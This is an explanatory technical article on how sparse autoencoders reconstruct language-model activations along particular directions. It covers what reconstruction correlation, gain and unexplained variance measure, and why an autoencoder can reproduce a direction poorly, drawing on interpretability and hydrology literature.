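# Does low reconstruction correlation along a direction mean that a sparse autoencoder has lost something the model uses?

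## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder to preserve a direction?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It turns each activation into a code with only a few nonzero entries, then rebuilds the activation from that code. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs because the entries of the code are often easier to understand than the model's own neurons. The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original, and how much the error matters depends on which part of the activation it affects.

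### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each next token from the ones before it. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector x. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, researchers most often study a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output to the stream, so later layers depend on earlier ones only through this running total. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

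The individual coordinates of the stream have no special significance. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So it makes more sense to study directions. A direction u is a vector of length one that may point anywhere in activation space, and the projection of x onto it is the dot product s = u · x. For instance, if x = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then s = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Each token gives one value of s. If u tracks whether a text is in French, s will be high on French tokens and low on the rest. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites considerable earlier evidence that networks have interpretable directions of this kind.

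One way researchers find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts some property from x, on labelled examples. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, are the direction. A probe can also learn properties it wasn't meant to predict. One test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, deliberately starts from a probe that has learned a person's gender as well as the profession it was meant to predict. Researchers can also find a direction without training a classifier, by averaging the activations over labelled examples that have the property, subtracting the average over examples that lack it, and scaling the difference to length one.

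Principal components need no labels. The first is the direction along which the activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models, because a few activation dimensions take enormous values at a few token positions. The last common source of directions is the SAE itself, which learns a large set of them in training.

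Probing finds directions that let an outside observer read information from the activation, and principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. Neither method tests what later layers do with the values along those directions.

### How the autoencoder works

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the baseline design, which follows Bricken and colleagues. The encoder comes first. It subtracts a fixed vector b from the activation, multiplies by a matrix W, adds a second fixed vector c, and replaces every negative result with zero (the operation called ReLU):

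z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The result z is the sparse code. Its entries are called latents, and nearly all of them are zero on any one token. There are far more latents than dimensions in x. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for a 512-dimensional activation, and in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

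The decoder then adds up one vector per latent, each scaled by how active that latent is:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vectors d₁ to dₘ are the decoder vectors, and in the baseline design they all have length one. These are the directions that the SAE supplies. Training adjusts W, b, c and the decoder vectors to make the following loss small on average over a large set of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

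The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term penalizes the total activity of the code, and the constant λ sets how much accuracy training gives up for a sparser code. If the decoder vectors were not fixed at unit length, training could shrink every latent and lengthen every decoder vector to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

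Later designs mostly change how they enforce sparsity. Gao and colleagues keep the k largest latents on each token and set the others to zero. Because this guarantees sparsity, their main loss is just the squared error. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a variant called JumpReLU for their SAEs on the Qwen3 models. It gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes any value below it, and penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their values. For the smallest Qwen3 model, they evaluated SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target of 80 or 160 active latents per token.

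An SAE needs some constraint of this sort. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without one, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything in it. Extreme sparsity is no better. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct perfectly by covering the space with latents, but would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". SAEs used in practice fall between these extremes, and their sparsity makes their reconstructions somewhat inaccurate.

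That inaccuracy is the reconstruction error, the vector x − x̂. Its component along u is s − ŝ, where ŝ = u · x̂ is the projection of the reconstruction. Taking the dot product of u with the decoder's sum gives

ŝ = u · b + z₁(u · d₁) + z₂(u · d₂) + … + zₘ(u · dₘ)

so every active latent whose decoder vector has some component along u contributes to ŝ. To preserve a direction is to bring ŝ close to s on token after token, and any combination of latents that does so will serve. The SAE need not have a latent that points along u. Delisle and Tan give a striking case. Five of their ten SAEs had no latent closely aligned with the first principal component, yet error along that component made up less than 0.3 percent of the total reconstruction error. Dozens of partly aligned latents rebuilt it between them, and their sideways contributions could cancel out.

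The loss does not depend on what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues say that their training does not use the directions' effects on the model's output, so those effects can serve as an independent check. The squared error therefore penalizes a unit of error along a direction equally whether or not later layers use that direction.

The independent check is to run the model on a text and replace x with its reconstruction x̂ at each token in the SAE's layer. The remaining layers then compute their predictions from x̂, and any change in the output is the effect of the reconstruction error.

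### Scores for the whole vector

Papers that introduce SAEs usually report a few scores, some comparing x̂ with x and others comparing the model's outputs before and after x̂ replaces x.

The most common measure of how well an SAE reconstructs the activation itself is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the mean of ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average would get 1. Many papers instead report the variance explained, which is one minus the FVU. Definitions vary slightly. For example, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) defines explained variance using the variance of the error, so a constant offset in the reconstruction doesn't affect the score. Cosine similarity, also common, is the average cosine of the angle between x and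 x̂. It ignores length, so an SAE that halved every activation would still score 1.

FVU has a simple relation to single directions. Take any full set of directions at right angles to one another. The squared error is the sum of the squared errors along each of them, and the total variance is the sum of their variances. It follows that

FVU = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

where wᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction i, and Vᵢ is the unexplained share along it (the mean squared difference between s and ŝ, divided by the variance of s). FVU is a weighted average, in other words, and the weights are variances. In a stream of 4,000 dimensions the average direction holds 0.025 percent of the variance. An SAE could replace the values along such a direction with their average and add only 0.00025 to its FVU.

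Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96 percent of the variance, but they leave 33 percent of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. That component holds about 99.9 percent of the total variance, and the SAEs reconstruct it almost exactly. Qwen-2.5-7B is an extreme case, and the gap was smaller in the other models, but a reader could not tell how large the gap is from the overall figure alone.

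To score the effect on the model's output, researchers report how much cross-entropy rises when x̂ replaces x. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They can also use the KL divergence, the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q), where p is now the original next-token distribution and q is the new one. Both are in nats if the logarithms are natural, but they can disagree. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and the substitution swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. Cross-entropy on that token doesn't change, while the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

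An SAE's reconstruction error on the activation does not fully determine its effect on the model's output. Gao and colleagues found that, at equal squared error, SAEs that kept the k largest latents did less damage to the model's predictions than other designs. Squared error did follow a clean power law with both output measures when they varied only the SAE's size and held its sparsity fixed. In the Qwen3 SAEs, He and colleagues found that the number of active latents had little effect on the variance explained, but more active latents generally brought the model's loss closer to the original.

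A rise in cross-entropy is hard to judge on its own, so many papers convert it into a percentage called loss recovered. The conversion needs a worst case, and the usual choice is zero ablation, in which the experimenter replaces the activation with a vector of zeros:

loss recovered = (loss under zero ablation − loss with the SAE) / (loss under zero ablation − original loss)

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, the SAE raises it to 3, and zero ablation raises it to 13. The score is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91 percent, even though the model has become much worse at its task. Its typical probability on the correct token has fallen from 13.5 percent to 5 percent. The score is high because setting the whole residual stream to zero wipes out everything that the earlier layers computed. The resulting loss of 13 is worse than the 10.8 that comes from guessing evenly among 50,000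 tokens. If the same SAE were on a component whose removal raised the loss only to 4, the same rise from 2 to 3 would give a score of 50 percent.

The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained recovers 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss on the zero-ablation scale, yet GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so they prefer the compute figure. The zero-ablation score also barely distinguishes between SAEs near the top of the scale. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.995 and one trained on 500 million scored 0.997. Those SAEs had well over a thousand active latents per token, many more than most users would accept, which makes high scores easier to reach.

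Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. In their tests, the Matryoshka design did slightly worse than its rivals on the traditional scores but substantially better at keeping separate concepts apart. Gupte and colleagues point out that an average score of 0.99 is possible even when 5 percent of the latents are working badly, as long as the others compensate. Their numbers are illustrative, not measured, but the arithmetic of the weighted average above supports the same point for directions.

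The usual scores are of limited help for a chosen direction u. FVU and cosine similarity pool all directions and do not measure effects on the model's output. Cross-entropy, KL divergence and loss recovered do measure those effects, but only for the entire error vector at once. Two narrower questions concern u itself. The first is whether the reconstruction has the same values along u as the original activation. This depends on the SAE, and one can study it by correlating s with ŝ over many tokens, without running the rest of the model. The second is whether the model uses those values. Experimenters investigate this by removing the variation along u and measuring the change in the output, and the answer does not depend on the SAE.

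## What does the correlation between input and reconstruction measure?

Each token of a text gives a pair of numbers: s, the projection of the original activation onto the direction u, and ŝ, the projection of the SAE's reconstruction onto u. On a scatter plot of ŝ against s, a perfect SAE would put every point on the line ŝ = s. The Pearson correlation r measures how closely the points fit a straight line. It equals 1 when they lie exactly on any upward-sloping line, so an SAE can reach r = 1 even if every reconstructed value is wrong.

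### Correlation, gain and unexplained share

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of s over some chosen set of tokens, and let μ̂ and σ̂ be the same for ŝ. The correlation along u is

r = [mean of (s − μ)(ŝ − μ̂)] / (σσ̂)

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. It is undefined if the SAE returns the same value on every token, because σ̂ is then 0.

The gain, g = σ̂/σ, is the spread of the reconstructed values divided by the spread of the originals. The unexplained share, V, is again the mean of (s − ŝ)² divided by σ². An SAE that always returns μ has V = 1, and one with a larger mean squared error has V > 1.

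V follows from r, g and the two means. The mean square of any quantity is its variance plus the square of its mean. The error s − ŝ has mean μ − μ̂, and its variance is σ² + σ̂² − 2rσσ̂. Adding the squared mean and dividing everything by σ² gives

V = 1 + g² − 2gr + (μ − μ̂)²/σ²

Hydrologists use the same identity to judge models of river flow. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009) derive it in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* for the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard score in hydrology. This score equals 1 − V when s is the observed flow and ŝ is the simulated flow.

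### What the correlation leaves out

Suppose an SAE returns half of s on every token. Then r = 1 and g = 0.5, so V = 1 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.25, and a quarter of the variance is unexplained despite the perfect correlation. Now suppose it returns s plus a constant of 2σ. Both r and g are 1, but V is 4, four times the error of an SAE that always returned the mean of s.

The correlation also doesn't distinguish lost signal from added noise. If s is the sum of two independent signals with equal variance and the SAE returns only one of them, then r = 0.71, g = 0.71 and V = 0.5. If the SAE returns all of s plus independent noise with the same variance as s, r is again 0.71, but g = 1.41 and V = 1. The gain distinguishes the first case, where half the signal is lost, from the second, where none is.

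It helps to rearrange the formula:

V = (1 − r²) + (g − r)² + (μ − μ̂)²/σ²

Rescaling ŝ and shifting it by a constant can remove the last two terms but cannot reduce 1 − r². The smallest possible V for a given r is therefore 1 − r², which the SAE reaches when g = r and the means agree. At r = 0.3 that minimum is 0.91, so at least 91 percent of the variance along u is unexplained. If the means agree but the gain is 1, V is 1.4 at the same r. When the means agree, a reconstruction has lower error than the constant μ only if g is less than 2r.

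Training on squared error pushes an SAE towards g = r. For a fixed set of sparse codes, finding the best b and decoder vectors is an ordinary linear regression of x on the latents. At the optimum, the error averages zero and is uncorrelated with every latent, and therefore with ŝ. The covariance of s and ŝ then equals the variance of ŝ, so g = r along every direction. This holds only on the training tokens, and only if the decoder vectors can have any length. A penalty on the size of the latents can lower g, and new text can raise or lower it.

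A gain below 1 is therefore not in itself a sign of a fault. Gupta and colleagues note the same effect in river models, where minimizing squared error favours simulations that vary less than the real flow. Stretching the values back to their original spread would increase the error, raising V from 0.75 to 1 when r = 0.5.

### Scores that resemble r

The cosine similarity between x and x̂ compares all the coordinates on one token, while r compares one coordinate across many tokens. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses this cosine to measure how well an SAE reconstructs "directions". In that paper, "direction" means the way each activation vector points, which changes from token to token, rather than a fixed u.

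The cosine between the whole list of s values and the whole list of ŝ values equals r only after subtracting the mean from each list. For example, if s and ŝ both have mean 10 and standard deviation 1 and vary independently, their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, but their correlation is zero.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an Alignment Forum post, uses a different cosine to test SAEs on the refusal direction of a small chatbot, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, at the last token. The post computes this difference from the original activations (d) and from the reconstructions (d̂), then takes the cosine between the two vectors. If d = (1, 0) and d̂ = (1, 1), the two kinds of instruction are as far apart along d as they were before, but the cosine is 0.71. If d̂ = (0.1, 0), the cosine is 1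 even though the gap has shrunk by nine-tenths. The post adds a relative squared error, ‖d − d̂‖²/‖d‖², to account for length. Both scores compare averages, so unlike r, neither reflects how well the SAE preserves differences among the harmful instructions.

The R² that papers report for the whole activation is 1 − FVU, which pools all directions, so it is not the square of r. Even along a single direction, 1 − V equals r² only if g = r and the means agree. Some papers do use squared correlations under a similar name. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) defines "variance explained" by squaring the covariance for each coordinate and dividing by the product of the two variances. An SAE that halved every activation would get a perfect score on that measure, but its FVU would be at least 0.25.

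Probe accuracy can differ from r even more, depending on whether the experimenter refits the probe. Suppose s is 4 on the half of tokens where a feature is present and 0 on the rest, and a probe detects the feature when s is above 2. If the SAE returns 0.4s, every reconstructed value falls below 2 and the original probe drops to 50 percent accuracy, although r = 1. A new probe trained on the reconstructions would learn a lower threshold and make no errors.

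*FaithfulSAE* (2025) refits its probes, training logistic regression classifiers on reconstructed activations for four text classification tasks. A refitted classifier can use any direction in x̂, including directions that had nothing to do with the label in x. If an activation has two independent coordinates and the SAE swaps them, refitted probes do as well as before, but r along each coordinate is zero. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves a general version for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights. On a fixed set of tokens, refitted predictions stay the same for every possible target if and only if the dot products between the tokens' activations stay the same. Rotating activation space preserves these dot products, so it leaves refitted predictions unchanged. The language model's later layers cannot adjust to a rotation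 because their weights are fixed.

Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra loss term that penalizes changes in refitted predictions. Across three pairs of runs, the term reduced those changes by 10.6 to 11.4 percent, while the normalized squared error changed by less than a third of a percent. This suggests that refitted accuracy is partly independent of squared error in real SAEs too, though three pairs at one layer of one small model are limited evidence.

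### A rare feature over a busy background

Suppose a feature adds 5 units to s on 1 percent of tokens and nothing on the rest. The remainder of s is background variation, independent of the feature, with a standard deviation of 1. The feature's contribution has variance 5² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.2475, and the background has variance 1, so the background accounts for about 80 percent of the total variance of 1.2475.

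If an SAE returns one of these parts exactly and replaces the other with a constant, the covariance of s and ŝ equals the variance of the part it kept. It follows that

r = √(variance kept / total variance)

An SAE that reconstructs the feature perfectly but drops the background has r = √(0.2475/1.2475) = 0.45, while one that reconstructs the background perfectly but drops the feature has r = √(1/1.2475) = 0.90. Ranking SAEs by r would therefore favor the second SAE, even though its reconstruction contains none of the feature along u.

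Changing the text changes the ranking, even though both SAEs stay the same. The table gives r and V for three frequencies of the feature, assuming the SAE that drops the feature returns zero in its place.

| Tokens with the feature | Feature kept, background dropped | Background kept, feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | r = 0.45, V = 0.80 | r = 0.90, V = 0.20 |
| 20% | r = 0.89, V = 0.20 | r = 0.45, V = 1.00 |
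| 50% | r = 0.93, V = 0.14 | r = 0.37, V = 1.72 |

The SAE that keeps the feature has a mean squared error of exactly 1 in every row. Its correlation doubles because the feature contributes more of the variance when it occurs more often. Both SAEs have r = 0.71 when the feature is present on about 4 percent of tokens. In the top row, V gives the same misleading order as r because it also divides by the total variance.

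Computing r only on tokens that have the feature makes the problem worse. On those tokens, s is 5 plus background. The SAE that drops the feature still reconstructs the background perfectly, so it gets r = 1 with a constant offset of −5. The SAE that keeps the feature returns 5 every time, so its r is undefined. The test needs tokens both with and without the feature, in proportions where the feature accounts for a good part of the variance.

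Rare signals can also dominate r if they are large enough. Suppose the first of every 128 tokens has a value 300 units above the others along some direction, and the others vary with a standard deviation of 1. An SAE that reproduced only the spike would have r = 0.999. Computing r without the first position would show that the SAE had captured none of the variation among the other 127 tokens. Delisle and Tan report that leaving out the first position cuts the first principal component's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97 percent to 3 percent. Leaving it out is not enough in every model, however. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the component still holds 99.7 percent of the variance without the first position.

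How well an SAE reconstructs its input also depends on the kind of text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the same chatbot, one trained on web text and the other on chat logs. Each explained about 81 percent of the variance on the kind of text it was trained on. On the other kind, the chat SAE explained 74 percent and the web SAE 75 percent. These scores are for the whole vector, and a single direction could change by much more or not at all.

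### What to state alongside r

A reported value of r should come with a description of the tokens used to calculate it, including which text they came from, how long the passages were, and whether they included special tokens. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, exclude padding and the markers for the beginning and end of a text because some existing SAEs were trained without them. For a rare feature, the number of tokens that have it matters more than the total. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* averages its general scores over 20 passages of 2,048 tokens each. A feature present on one token in 10,000 would appear about four times in a sample of that size, which is too few for a stable correlation.

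Researchers should also report which means they subtracted. The Pearson correlation uses the means over the tokens under evaluation, but scores based on squared error differ in which mean they use. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures variance around the mean of the training set, while the post on the chatbot uses the mean of the evaluation batch. If the new text has shifted by 2σ along u since training, the variance around the old mean is σ² + 4σ² = 5σ². The same reconstruction error then gives an unexplained share one fifth as large as it would be with the new mean.

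The gain and the difference in means should be reported with r, because calculating V requires them. Hydrologists have debated whether to combine such numbers. Gupta and colleagues merge the correlation, the gain and the ratio of the means into one score. *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, which evaluates three streamflow models at 1,021 gauges in the United States, argues that composite scores are subjective and that their components are easier to interpret. For an SAE, separate numbers are better because a wrong scale and a missing signal need different fixes. All of the numbers can be computed from the same list of pairs.

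Finally, a report should give r on passages where the feature is present on some tokens and absent on others. In the example above, the SAE that keeps the feature would have r = 0.45 on general text and 0.89 on passages where a fifth of the tokens have the feature, while the SAE that drops it would have 0.90 and 0.45. The average of s − ŝ over the tokens that have the feature shows the difference more clearly, because it is 0 for the SAE that keeps the feature and 5 for the one that drops it, however rare the feature is.

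## Why would an SAE reproduce a direction poorly?

An SAE's limited number of latents, sparsity requirement, squared-error loss and training text can each cause low reconstruction correlation along a direction. Several of these causes can affect the same direction.

### Too little variance

Replacing s with its mean adds only the variance along u to the squared error, so reconstructing a direction with a variance of 0.25 can reduce the error by only 1/64 as much as reconstructing one with a variance of 16. Deshpande gives an exact version of this result for a simpler compressor that keeps a limited number of directions and has no sparsity requirement. It minimizes error by keeping the directions with the highest variance, and the error from omitting any other direction is proportional to that direction's variance.

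Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, shows how sharp the cutoff can be. Take several independent signals with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, and suppose an encoder has a limited number of bits to describe them with the lowest possible total squared error. The best scheme, known as reverse water-filling, sets a single error level D. A signal whose variance exceeds D gets enough bits to bring its mean squared error down to D. Any other signal gets no bits, and the decoder returns its mean. A signal that gets bits has V = D/σ², and because the optimal reconstruction has g = r, it follows that r = √(1 − D/σ²). With D = 1, four signals fare as follows:

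| Variance | Bits per value | Mean squared error | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Strictly, r is undefined in the last two rows, and zero is the value the formula approaches as the variance falls to D. The whole reconstruction explains 85 percent of the variance but contains nothing of two of the four signals.

The comparison to a Gaussian coder is only an analogy, because an SAE limits the number of active latents instead of bits, activations are not Gaussian, and the decoder vectors are not orthogonal. A weak signal can also survive if it rises and falls with a strong one, since a single latent can then carry both.

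Deshpande tested whether the extra loss term described earlier could help SAEs preserve weak signals, using synthetic data in which one group of features had lower amplitudes than the rest. A version of the term that gave more weight to predictions about that group cut the median error in those predictions by 25 percent, from 0.176 to 0.133, and lowered the error in all ten pairs of runs. The overall reconstruction error did not increase. The SAEs evidently had the capacity to represent the weak features better but did not use it when trained on squared error alone.

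In language models, Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component, the largest source of competition, from the activations before training the SAE. The error in the remaining directions fell by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models they tested. Competition from one very large direction therefore accounts for a large part of the problem in Qwen and a small part in the other models.

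A signal can also have a large total variance but little along any one direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified activation with a fixed component along one direction and Gaussian variation spread evenly over many others, and argues that sparsity suppresses the Gaussian variation. Suppose this variation covers 100 directions and the SAE keeps the ten largest components on each token. The SAE captures about 44 percent of the variance, and r is 0.66 along each of the 100 directions. If the same variation lay in only ten directions, the SAE could reproduce all of it.

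### Interference from other features

An SAE may have the right decoder vectors and still compute the wrong values for its latents. Models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. If another active feature's direction overlaps with a latent's encoder weights, it changes that latent's value.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. Three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. They partly cancel, leaving an activation of (0.17, 0.30). An SAE whose encoder and decoder both use the true feature directions gives the three latents values of 0.3, 0 and 0. Its reconstruction is (0, 0.30), which matches the second coordinate but loses the first. The same decoder vectors would have reproduced both coordinates with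 latent values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the error comes from the encoder.

Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE of this kind minimizes reconstruction error for certain arrangements of features, in a model without biases or a sparsity penalty. The SAE recovers the features exactly only when they are so sparse that two are almost never active at the same time.

Interference in the code does not always lower r. In another of their examples, two features with values of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions along one axis, so the activation there is 0.2. The latents are 0.2 and 0, which misrepresents both features. The reconstruction is still correct at 0.2, because the features had already partly cancelled in the model's own activation.

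*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the interference between two latents as the product of the cosine between their decoder vectors, the share of tokens on which both are active, and the average product of their values on those tokens. Two latents whose decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.5 do not interfere if they are never active together. With a cosine of 0.1, the interference is 0.2 if both latents are active on 10 percent of tokens with an average product of 20, or on 1 percent with an average product of 200. The measure describes how the parts of a reconstruction combine, and neither its size nor its sign determines whether the reconstruction error rises. In SAEs trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found that the more constrained designs selectively reduced overlap among latents that are active together.

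Small overlaps between u and the decoder vectors of other features lower the correlation most when the signal along u varies little. Suppose 50 latents for other features are active, each decoder vector has a component of 0.1 or −0.1 along u, and each latent's activation has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The combined error along u has a variance of 50 × 0.1² = 0.5. If the SAE otherwise reconstructs s exactly, r is 0.94 when s has a standard deviation of 2, but 0.58 when s has a standard deviation of 0.5.

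### Features too rare to get a latent

A feature that adds a units to s on a fraction p of tokens contributes a²p(1 − p) to the variance of s, which is roughly how much squared error training can remove by giving the feature a latent. A feature of size 5 on one token in 10,000 contributes 0.0025. A feature of size 1 on one token in 100 contributes 0.0099, about four times as much, so an SAE with room for only one of them reduces error more by representing the weaker but more common feature.

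In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested which features SAEs find by building artificial activations from known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. In the more realistic version, a feature could appear in anywhere from one in about 300,000 activations to one in 16. The researchers trained SAEs of four designs on this data, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the true numbers. They then checked whether each feature had a decoder vector pointing in nearly the same direction.

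All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, while TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every activation, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. In a simpler version of the data, every feature was equally rare, active on 0.625 percent of activations. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, while the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found close matches for just 3 of the 3,200, even though it explained about 67 percent of the variance. Those three designs must have settled on a different set of vectors for some reason other than differences in rarity. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

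An SAE can also miss a feature without r being low along that feature's direction. The artificial features point in random directions, so the variance is spread fairly evenly. With 71 percent of it explained, r should be around 0.84 along a typical direction, whether or not the SAE has recovered a feature there. A feature active on one activation in 10,000 accounts for about 0.05 percent of the variance along its own direction. Dropping it barely changes r, except on text where the feature is much more common, as in the rare-feature example of the previous section.

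Results on a real model also indicate that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while forcing every decoder vector to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. With a JumpReLU design, the restricted SAE explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for an unrestricted one. Across designs, the restricted SAEs also scored close to ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting concepts from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers present these results as a criticism of the usual tests rather than a judgment on SAEs.

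### Signals that an optimal SAE leaves out

More latents and better training would not necessarily recover a missing signal. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) asks what can remain in the reconstruction error when the loss is at a minimum. The theory leaves out the encoder, lets the latents take any non-negative values, and uses the baseline loss with 2λ in place of λ.

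Suppose the SAE omits a signal along u entirely. Let t be the signal minus its mean, and σ² its variance. One way to bring it back is to add a small copy of t to an existing latent whose decoder vector d has some component along u. This reduces the squared error at a rate proportional to (d · u)σ². But latents cannot be negative. If t is negative on some tokens where the latent is zero, the latent must also rise by a constant on every token, which increases the sparsity penalty. The signal can stay in the error only if, for every latent,

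−d · u lies between the smallest and largest values of λt/σ² on tokens where the latent is zero.

For example, suppose t is 1 on half of all tokens and −1 on the rest, and takes both values while each latent is off. With λ = 0.1, the condition holds as long as every decoder vector's cosine with u is between −0.1 and 0.1. Doubling λ widens this range to ±0.2. Halving the signal has the same effect, because σ² falls by a factor of four while t falls by a factor of two. A stronger sparsity penalty or a weaker signal therefore makes it easier for the omission to persist.

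When features form a hierarchy, the condition fails except by coincidence. A "labrador" feature is never present when a "dog" latent is off, so t has only one value on those tokens and the permitted range shrinks to a point. Dorrell concludes that an optimal SAE with a "dog" latent must absorb the labrador direction into it, however different the two directions are. The signals most likely to stay in the error are those that vary freely while each latent is off.

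Dorrell checked a related condition, which governs how latents may relate to one another, on an SAE for GPT-2 small. Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the web text used in training, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The residual condition also failed on code, most clearly for latents that represented formatting in ordinary prose and responded to whitespace in programs. This suggests that the error contained structure that an SAE trained on code could have captured.

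Dorrell derived the conditions for an idealized dictionary, not for any particular encoder, and they are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. They show that an SAE can stably omit a signal, but not how often this explains a low r in practice.

### Training text that lacks the concept

The refusal-direction experiment from the previous section directly compares web text and chat logs as training data, because its two SAEs shared a design, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. The chat SAE reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully by both cosine and relative squared error, even though it used fewer latents per token on chat text (57, compared with 75 for the web-text SAE).

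The experimenters also tried to build the refusal direction out of a few latents, choosing the weights by regression. They needed more than 32 latents from the web SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

The training text mattered more than the model that supplied the activations. An SAE trained on chat logs with the base model (the version before chat training) reconstructed the chatbot's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on web text with the chatbot. This is likely because harmful instructions are much rarer on the web than in chat logs, which would make this another case of a rare feature without a good latent. The evidence comes from one small model, with one SAE for each combination of text and model, and neither measure is a substitute for r.

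### What the error contains

By 2024, researchers had found that SAE error seemed to level off above zero as SAEs grew larger. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the remaining error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the error vector x − x̂ on about 247,000 tokens. They then used 150,000 of those tokens to fit a linear map that predicts the error from x, and tested the map on the other 97,000.

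The map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance (its R²), depending on the SAE. If an SAE replaced the values along some directions with their means and reproduced everything else perfectly, its error would be the part of x along those directions, minus a constant. That is a linear function of x, so R² would be 100 percent. If the errors were unrelated to x, R² would be near zero. Engels and colleagues infer that the SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces, or sets of directions. R² fell as the SAEs got wider or used more active latents, as one would expect if the additional latents captured missing directions.

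If an SAE shrank every activation x by the same factor, its error would be an exact linear function of x, even though r would be 1 along every direction. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the originals. If the map were only correcting for this, its predictions would point the same way as x, but their cosine with x was around 0.5. Uniform shrinkage therefore can't be the full explanation, though the SAE could still be shrinking certain directions, which would lower g there and leave r high. A large R² is good evidence of systematic loss, but finding the directions with low r requires measuring r along each one.

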